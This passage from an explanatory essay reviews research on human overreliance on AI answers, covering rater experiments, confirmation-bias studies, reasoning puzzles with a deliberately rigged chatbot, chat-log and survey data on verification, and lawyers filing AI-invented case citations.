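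In a later round, people from the same pool rated all 1,918 sentences again in four groups of about 470. By then many of them had practised on this task or similar ones. Without help they were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the earlier group without help.

Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. The full output, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). Without the confidence figure, the output made no significant difference to accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting AI help as raters improve.

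Practised raters may have learned to find for themselves the sort of evidence the AI supplied. Its quotes would then help them little, but its verdicts could still mislead them. Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker raters dropping out, because the researchers did not follow a fixed group from round to round.

The change makes another of the study's results harder to interpret. Between the second round and this one, the researchers combined the AI's verdicts with the votes of people who had seen evidence. The combination judged 91.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 89.3% when they used first-round votes from people who had no help. But the people with evidence had more practice. When practised people worked without help in the last round, the combination reached 90.3%, and evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Much of the two-point gain could therefore have come from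 practice.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up led by Jain, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried other kinds of help on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. They focused on 191 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

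Most of that gain came from people adopting correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Seeing a second answer may stop people from treating the first as certain, but it doesn't show them which of the two to reject.

The researchers also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the AI had low confidence in. This helped with questions that divide naturally, with a 25-point gain on questions about long texts. It didn't help with detecting deception, since people can check what each part of a conversation is about and still miss whether the speaker is lying.

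### Twenty minutes of research

DeepMind's raters did best when they saw evidence without a verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who saw the AI's answer before checking it, in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that hardly anybody speaks. People first gave their answer as a probability, then questioned a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for about seven minutes and gave a final probability. They could not search the web, but the instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the chatbot. They knew that it was usually but not always right. Asked directly, it answered three of each person's four questions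 correctly.

People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. After an average shift, someone who began 50% confident in the chatbot's answer would end about 82% confident if it was right and 69% confident if it was wrong.

Each of the 192 people had one question that the chatbot got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of them still ended with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information. Cross-examination can therefore help people reach the right answer, but it depends on the AI contradicting itself. A model whose wrong answers were consistent with each other would give people less to notice.

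Half of the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they began. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but people who read both arguments did better when the chatbot was wrong. Si and colleagues had also found that people did better when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right. The DeepMind debate showed neither effect, so the effect of hearing both sides seems to depend on how the AI presents them.

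The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants gave a probability before seeing any AI answer, another after reading the answer and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. They recorded their screens and could not consult other AI systems. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

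After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Their final accuracy was 73% or 74%, depending on the group. They would have scored 75% by always copying GPT-4's answer.

Research raised the average probability that people gave to the right answer, but this can happen without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person gives every AI answer a 70% chance of being right, then raises this to 85% every time after doing some research. If the AI is right on three questions in four, the average probability the person gives to the right answer rises from 60% to 67.5%, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

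Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. The AI's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, pulling everyone's scores towards the AI's own. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

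### How a full check can miss an error

An AI answer usually contains several claims, and most of them can be true even when its conclusion is false. A person who confirms the true ones may still not have tested the claim that matters. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this happened in their study, and that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

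One of their questions asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word. GPT-4's answer explained that word but also translated the opening of the sentence, which was the same in both options. Someone who looked up the opening would find that GPT-4 had translated it correctly, but this wouldn't help them tell which option was right.

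Suppose an AI answer is wrong 25% of the time, and a wrong answer contains five claims, one of them false. A person who checks two claims at random has a 40% chance of finding the false one. If both claims hold up, the chance that the answer is wrong should fall only to about 17%. If the person instead checks the two easiest claims, and the error is always in a harder one, the chance should stay at 25%. Both checks take the same time and may leave the person equally reassured.

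Even someone who checks the right claim can misjudge it. A person without legal training might find the relevant rule of evidence and not realise that an exception applies. In the study by Si and colleagues, misreading the evidence was the most common reason that participants with both passages and ChatGPT's explanation rejected a correct verdict. The same mistake can lead a person to accept an incorrect verdict.

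Such a person has paid the full cost of checking, but *d* is small. If a check costs $17.50 and the error rate is 25%, a check that catches 90% of errors is worthwhile when an error costs more than about $78. If the check catches only 10% of errors, it is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $700.

Everyone in both studies stated a probability before seeing the AI's answer, but doing so did not prevent any of this. Most knew little about the subjects and started close to a guess, so their first answers gave them little reason to doubt the AI's.

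The studies do not prove that confirmation bias was the cause, because a neutral person might also have found web pages that supported the wrong answer. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to research the same questions with or without seeing the AI's answers, then compare how confident they become in the AI's wrong answers.

Advice about what to check did not help either. Half of the 106 freelancers received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer, each with a note on its importance. These freelancers were no more accurate than the others, and in the first wave they did slightly worse (72% against 74%). An AI that misunderstands a problem may also be bad at showing people where its mistake is. For the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 28 of the 72 suggested questions were likely to lead a beginner in a helpful direction.

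People did better on other material in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where they used an AI assistant to review court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, yet people who used it caught most of its mistakes and were generally more accurate than either. The researchers counted an accepted error as overreliance only if unaided reviewers had judged the case correctly, which gives a lower figure than counting every accepted error. Reviewing one legal requirement at a time may also have made it clearer what each check had to establish.

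## Rewards, feedback and time pressure in reasoning puzzles

A person can research a question about surgery or contract law for twenty minutes and still miss an AI's error. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) instead used puzzles in which a person can catch a wrong answer in seconds. Its three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

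### A wrong answer that one addition exposes

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

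Checking an answer to one of these puzzles takes little time and only school arithmetic, but people have little reason to think of checking an answer that feels obviously right. In earlier results quoted in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), 455 people solved 38% of similar puzzles and gave the tempting wrong answer to 55%.

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles of this kind, reworded so that people would be less likely to recognise the famous ones.

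### An optional chatbot

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the screen, which they could use as much as they liked or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
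|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if they opened it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers, whether or not they opened it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without a chatbot answered correctly 45.8% of the time. Access to a chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by about 14 points when it was wrong (15 in the paper's abstract).

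Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time, but this rate comes from the first experiment and covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. The rate across all three experiments was 73.2%. In the first experiment, people followed a wrong answer in about 42% of cases when the puzzles on which they left the chatbot closed are included.

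Some of the people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it anyway. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and if the tempting answer made up the same share of wrong answers as in the earlier results, it accounted for nearly half of all unaided answers. The chatbot would then have raised the rate of that answer from nearly 50% to 80% among people who opened it. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents may have taken the chatbot's reply as confirmation.

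Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Part of this increase was justified, because even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy from 46% to 51%. But confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy. Confidence also did not clearly fall among people whose chatbot was wrong more often, though some of them never opened the chatbot on those puzzles.

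### Who chose to ask

The follow rates are hard to interpret because using the chatbot was optional. They leave out everyone who solved a puzzle without it, who may be the people most likely to catch a wrong answer. People who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often, while those with a higher Need for Cognition opened it less.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, on the whole, people didn't save the chatbot for puzzles they would have failed. When the chatbot was right, accuracy was 71%, and about 50 of those percentage points came from people who opened it and followed its answer. The other 21 came from the 46% of cases in which people left it closed, so they were right in about 45% of those cases, almost exactly the unaided average. That average could still hide two groups that offset each other, because strong solvers and people falsely sure of the tempting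 answer may both see no reason to ask.

If people who opened the chatbot would also have scored about 46% without it, a right answer from it raised their score to 93% and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. These effects are nearly twice as large as the headline effects, which are averages that include people who never opened it.

For the later experiments, Shaw and Nave also compared people who opened the chatbot at least twice with people who opened it once or never. The accuracy of frequent users rose and fell with the chatbot's, while the others scored much like people working alone. Shaw and Nave describe this as a dose–response relationship. But participants chose how often to open the chatbot, and frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less. The comparison of right and wrong chatbot answers is sounder because the researchers assigned those answers at random.

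### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone had access to the chatbot for all but one puzzle, which served as the unaided baseline.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a right answer, if they opened it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer, if they opened it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
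| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit made people less accurate with or without a chatbot. It did not make them open the chatbot more often, possibly because typing in a puzzle and reading the reply also takes time. Unanswered puzzles counted as wrong, so some of the drop in how often people followed the chatbot's right answers may come from people who ran out of time.

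It is unclear whether the time limit made people accept more wrong answers. The table shows no increase, but the paper's combined analysis of all three experiments does. In that analysis, people under time pressure followed about 80% of the wrong answers they saw. They rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. The two analyses may have treated unanswered puzzles differently.

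In the combined analysis of all participants, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when the chatbot was right and when people worked without it. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that a right chatbot protected people from time pressure. Frequent users did lose only 9 points when the chatbot was right, compared with 14 for people without it. People under time pressure who saw a right answer still did better than people who worked alone without a time limit.

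### Pay and feedback together

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 online participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got no bonus or feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer, if they opened the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed a wrong answer, if they opened the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
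| Correct, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With the bonus and feedback, people rejected wrong answers twice as often and followed slightly more of the right ones. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers widened from about 8 percentage points to 35, so they became better at telling the two apart rather than simply more distrustful of the chatbot.

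The last row shows that they also became much better at solving puzzles alone. Feedback can teach people that the obvious answer is wrong, which helps whether or not a chatbot suggests it. With a wrong chatbot, people did 12 points worse than unaided when they had no bonus or feedback, and 19 points worse when they had both. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the combination reduced the harm from a wrong chatbot, beyond making people better at the puzzles in general.

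Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show what either would do alone. A bonus raises the value of a right answer, and in the maze study a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Feedback can change what people believe about the chatbot.

### Feedback without pay, and pay without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied only feedback. Students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's initial answer.

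In the experiment with feedback after every question, 95% of students adopted the chatbot's final answer if the chatbot had always been right before, and 61% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no clear difference. Feedback alone can greatly reduce reliance on a consistently wrong chatbot, from 48% to 21% in the paper's summary figures.

The 61% is still surprising, since these students had just seen the chatbot fail four times out of four. But they knew little about the last question, which the researchers had picked for each student as the one they felt least sure of, and about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

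In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied pay and gave no feedback after each answer. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because a chatbot nearly always got these wrong. Some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In an experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, this pay reduced the average number of questions they asked the chatbot about from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It also raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% accuracy of paid participants who had no chatbot.

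Another of their experiments showed the AI's answer automatically, which removed the selection problem. Among unpaid participants, showing the answer cut "I don't know" responses from 35% to 1% and right answers from 27% to 7%. With pay, 7% of responses were "I don't know" and 14% were right. So the harm occurs even when people don't choose to ask, and small payments undo only some of it. But a question about the colour of a turtle can't be checked with one addition, and pay might do more where checking is easy.

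### Surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour in their experiments "cognitive surrender", meaning a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives a calculator as an example of offloading, since it does the sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

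The experiments did not directly observe whether people checked the AI's answers. Shaw and Nave counted following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting one as offloading if the person then solved the puzzle. So someone who tried to check a wrong answer but made a mistake and accepted it would count as having surrendered. If researchers secretly rigged a calculator to be wrong half the time, people's accuracy would also rise and fall with the calculator's, but hardly anyone would call using a calculator surrender.

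Participants also had good reason to expect right answers from the chatbot. In the earlier results on similar puzzles, ChatGPT-4 scored 96% and people scored 38%. Anyone who expected that kind of performance would do better to copy the chatbot than to trust their own reasoning. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best policy when the AI is more accurate.

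Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out this defence because their chatbot was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and whether their trust was reasonable depends on what they had grounds to believe. Under the study's payment rule, anyone who thought the chatbot was right more than half the time could expect to earn more by answering than by saying "I don't know".

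Checking takes so little time that reasonable trust probably doesn't fully explain why people skip it. Suppose that being right is worth 50 cents to someone, the chatbot is wrong 4% of the time and a check catches 90% of errors. By the break-even rule, the check is worth 1.8 cents, or about four seconds at $15 an hour. That may be just enough time for one addition, so even someone whose trust is well founded is close to the point where checking is worthwhile. At the true error rate of 50%, the check is worth 22.5 cents, or 54 seconds.

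People with feedback should therefore have moved towards checking, and many did. Shaw and Nave think the remaining reliance reflects something deeper than a belief about the chatbot's accuracy. But each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, and it gave a wrong answer on about three. Someone who opened it half the time would have seen one or two errors, which is little evidence against months of good experience. This explanation works less well for the students who followed a chatbot after four straight failures.

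Differences between people fit both interpretations. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, as expected if beliefs drive reliance. The odds were about a quarter as high for each additional standard deviation on a short intelligence test, which suggests that the ability to spot the error also mattered. A cleaner experiment would tell people in advance that the chatbot is wrong half the time. Anyone who still accepted the answer that the ball costs 10 cents without checking it could not be relying on the chatbot's good record.

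### When someone else bears part of the loss

Pay also matters at work, where the employer often bears most of the loss from a mistake. The model by Huang and colleagues gives an idea of how much this can reduce checking.

In the model's default setting, a successful task is worth 14 units more than a failed one to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. The worker bears the full cost of effort, while the employer counts only 30% of it. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Doing the task by hand costs a worker of medium speed 2.5 units.

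Suppose this worker puts effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking and catches a share *s ÷ (1 + s)* of the AI's errors. Maximum effort then catches half of them. Catching every error would be worth 0.35 × (0.75 × 14 − 2.5) = 2.8 units per task to the worker, so the worker chooses the effort that maximises

*2.8 · s ÷ (1 + s) − s*.

The best choice is *s* = 0.67, which catches 40% of errors. The same calculation with the employer's stakes gives maximum effort and 50%.

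If the employer pays 0.2 units for each unit of checking effort, the worker raises *s* to 0.87 and catches 47% of errors, or about two more errors in every 100 tasks. The employer's net gain is about 0.18 units per task, although more than three quarters of the payment rewards effort the worker would have made anyway.

The reward does less for workers who are bad at spotting errors. It lowers the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile from 0.179 to 0.143 (the worker above has a skill of 0.5). Someone with a skill of 0.16 would start to check, but would catch only about 5% of errors, compared with 24% at maximum effort.

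A mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy can matter almost as much as the reward. If the first worker thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time instead of 65%, the worker catches 35% of errors instead of 40%. Feedback that corrected this belief would recover those five percentage points, compared with the six or seven gained by paying for checks.

An employer who pays workers to check answers also needs to see how much effort they make. Shaw and Nave could pay for right answers because they knew the solutions. An employer who doesn't know the solutions may have to judge effort by signs such as how long a document stayed open, but a worker can leave a document open without reading it.

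## How often people check in ordinary use

People in an experiment know they are being studied, and the AI often has a much higher error rate than usual. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems, but they seldom show whether an answer was right. They are therefore more useful for measuring how often people check than how often people accept errors.

### Half a million replies to chatbots

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) matched chatbot answers with the user's next message, producing 489,283 pairs from 98,007 English conversations. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had agreed to release.

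A language model sorted the replies. It first set aside those that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs, about three quarters of the total. It gave each of the remaining replies one of three labels. Suppose a chatbot says that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday:

| Label | What the user does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without questioning the answer | "Help me fill in the form" |
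| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation | "Where does it say that?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or offers another | "The notice says Monday" |

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the qualifying pairs, and much of this was disagreement. After a reply that accepted an answer, 10.1% of users' next replies were challenges and 8.2% were checks. Someone who challenges an answer already has a reason to doubt it, which may come from a search on another site or from prior knowledge.

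A human reviewer looked at 200 replies labeled as checks and 200 labeled as challenges, and agreed with 89% of the check labels and 92% of the challenge labels. Removing the mistaken labels would lower the total to about 26%. But nobody counted the checks and challenges the model missed, and including those would raise the total.

How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned 71% or more of the answers. These conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help, but only 5% of those that began with a writing task. Biswas and Lin did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so the pattern could reflect sceptical users, difficult tasks or unreliable answers.

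### Answers that mention sources without giving them

The researchers also searched the answers for language that invoked outside authority, such as "research" or "experts". They found it in 31.9% of qualifying pairs, whereas only 1.33% of answers contained a web address. In a small audit, only 67% of the authority matches were correct, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address.

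The 1.33% figure almost certainly understates how many links users saw, because a chatbot can display its sources in buttons or side panels that disappear when someone saves the conversation as text. Perplexity gives links, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contained a written web address. The ChatGPT and Gemini records had no comparable field for sources.

Users were more likely to question an answer if it included a web address. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 1.7 times as high for these answers as for those without one, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 1.9 times as high. The links may have prompted people to look closer, or people who were already asking for evidence may have received more links. Expressions of uncertainty made much less difference, with ratios 1.10 times as high for checking and 1.04 times as high for challenging.

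### What the transcripts miss

The records do not show whether anyone clicked a link, searched the web, asked a colleague or worked out the answer on paper. Someone who confirms every answer without saying so and then asks the next question counts as accepting all of them. The study also leaves out answers that got no reply. Some of those users will have left satisfied, and others gone to another site to check.

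A logged check may also be weak, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is only asking the same chatbot again. The share of people who check properly could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

### What people say they do

Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace in a transcript. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never.

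A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on what was at stake. One of them was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed less logical, and when their knowledge was less useful for judging it. The first two reasons fit the break-even rule, since they concern the loss from an error and the chance of one. The third is harder to reconcile with the rule, because people who know little about a subject also find checking more difficult.

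*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) found that 84.6% of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria said they cross-checked AI output. The rate was 91.5% among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, and 80.8% among the others. People with slow or weak internet connections were somewhat less likely to report checking (81% against 87%), as one would expect if checking is harder for them, but that difference could be due to chance.

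These are percentages of people, while the 28.7% is a percentage of replies. If the 38% really do check everything, the 51% check one answer in four, and everyone uses chatbots equally, the two groups together would check about 51% of all answers. If the second group checks only one answer in 20, the figure falls to 41%. The survey responses also cover web searches, which don't appear in the transcripts, so someone who truthfully reports verifying everything could still appear in the logs to accept every answer.

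Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Ryser and colleagues cite a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Both this and their own result could be true, although they seem to contradict each other, because someone who checks only some answers could belong to both groups.

People may also exaggerate how often they check. Some people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified also admitted to using AI summaries uncritically. The survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, and two of them seem to have lost trust in ChatGPT as a result. Neither survey used a random sample. The African one recruited largely through social media, and 95% of its participants were under 35.

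### Clicks on AI search summaries

Browsing records capture some of what transcripts and surveys miss. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used March 2025 browsing data from 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. In April, the researchers repeated the participants' 68,879 Google searches and found that 18% produced an AI summary.

People clicked a source link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after visiting a page with a summary (26% of visits, compared with 16% for pages without one).

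The 1% click rate is far below the rates in experiments on source links, where participants had a question to settle and few other ways to check. Many Google searches, such as one for the spelling of a word, need no check. The method also misses some checks because it covered only the next page a person visited and recorded at most three links from each summary. Someone who searched again to confirm the summary would not count as having clicked a source.

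The drop from 15% to 8% does not prove that summaries discourage people from opening pages. Google showed summaries more often for long searches and for questions, which may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. A click is also an imperfect sign of checking, since many people open a page to read more.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Most of these everyday answers carry low stakes, but a lawyer who cites an invented case in court can face a fine and public embarrassment. Checking whether a case exists takes a minute or two in a legal database. If people simply weighed the effort of checking against the loss from a mistake, lawyers should rarely cite invented cases.

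The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), in which lawyers suing an airline filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the lawyers filed the document on March 1 and did not begin to admit the truth until May 25, even though their opponent and the court had already questioned the cases.

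Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, tracks later incidents in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Many court cases involving AI hallucinations do not involve lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 160 US cases with self-represented litigants in an October 2025 copy of a database of such cases, and analysed 114 involving lawyers. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected incidents, 64% of entries concern people or companies without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers. Someone without legal training may not know where to look up a case or how to read it, so the cases involving lawyers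 are a better test of whether people skip easy checks.

### Why a cheap check did not happen

If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, spending two minutes looking up a case costs $10. If citing an invented case always led to a $5,000 penalty, the check would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the case was invented was above 0.2%, or one in 500.

A lawyer can make that calculation only if they know that AI tools sometimes make up cases. One of the lawyers in *Mata* testified that he had wrongly believed ChatGPT could not do so. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the 114 US cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be inaccurate. If lawyers fail to check because they are unaware of the risk, that fits a version of the cost account in which people act on the risk they perceive.

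Other people may never consider the risk. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a non-existent case. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A person who sees such a response above ordinary search results may not think of it as AI advice. A lawyer who signs a colleague's draft may assume the colleague has checked it.

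Deadlines make a short check more expensive. If a lawyer's time is worth ten times as much as usual in the last hour before a filing, looking up a case costs $100 and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%. If the lawyer also expects only one invented case in ten to lead to a penalty, the threshold rises to 20%. Pfefferkorn describes heavy caseloads and limited support in small practices, and 90% of the firms in the sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. But most American law firms are small, and the court records do not show how rushed each lawyer was.

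Ignorance of AI's mistakes cannot explain every failure to check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed quotations that did not exist. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He must have known that AI makes mistakes, so haste, habit or reluctance to reread the decisions seems a more likely explanation.

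Verification cost can explain almost any unchecked citation after the fact if we can freely choose the perceived risk, the value of time and the chance of a penalty. The cases in the database rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which an easy check and a large penalty are enough to make people check. They cannot show how often lawyers fail to check, because the database leaves out everyone who found an invented case and deleted it. If AI tools put invented cases into 100,000 drafts and lawyers caught 98% of those drafts, 2,000 drafts would still reach a court.

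False citations can be counted more systematically in scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these. Looking up a cited paper also takes little effort, and researchers are seldom fined for citing one that doesn't exist.

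### Fewer invented cases, but harder errors

Charlotin's database lists 462 court cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth as of November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models. If that is right, lawyers are filing fewer invented cases because their drafts contain fewer, and the decline is not evidence that they check more.

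The remaining errors may take longer to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a real case cited for something it does not say. A database search confirms that the case exists, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law, but the lawyer has to read the relevant part of the decision to find the mistake.

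Looking up the name still costs $10 but catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose reading the decision takes 20 minutes, which costs $100. If an error is certain to bring a $5,000 penalty, then under the break-even rule, reading is worthwhile only when the chance of such an error is above 2%, ten times the threshold for looking up the name.

### A simulation of checking in a group

Lawyers and other professionals also learn from colleagues what counts as normal care. Biswas explored this with a computer simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (August 2026). The simulation's results follow from the rules Biswas gave it, not from observations of real people.

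In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated users could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or check it. They tended to choose the option they expected to be worth most, with a right answer worth 1 point before the cost of effort. Each user also had neighbours in a network. When neighbours accepted answers unchecked, doing the same became more attractive by

*s × the share of neighbours who did so in the last round*,

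where *s* is the strength of the social pull. With hard tasks and a poor AI, users checked in 29% of cases when *s* was 0, but in only 0.2% when it was 0.6. The decline was gradual, with no sudden collapse at a particular value.

Biswas then set *s* to 0.3 and tried three remedies:

| Change | Share of cases checked |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% |
| Social pull 40% weaker | 17% |
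| Neighbours' checking also visible and attractive | 100% |

Lowering the verification cost had little effect in the model because the saving can be smaller than the social pull towards accepting answers unchecked. If 90% of a user's neighbours accept answers unchecked, that pull is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 points. The verification cost is at most 0.20 points, so cutting it to a quarter saves at most 0.15.

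However, the comparison favours visible checking, because Biswas gave it a strength of 1.0, more than three times the pull towards unchecked use. A user whose neighbours all checked therefore gained as much from joining them as from a right answer. With weaker settings, the recovery was only partial. In a separate analysis of hard tasks with a poor AI, verification cost affected overreliance more than any other factor tested.

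The model also assumes that people can see whether their neighbours checked. In an office, a colleague's finished brief looks much the same either way. Biswas proposes testing the idea in a field experiment or a long-term study that varies how easily people can see whether others checked.
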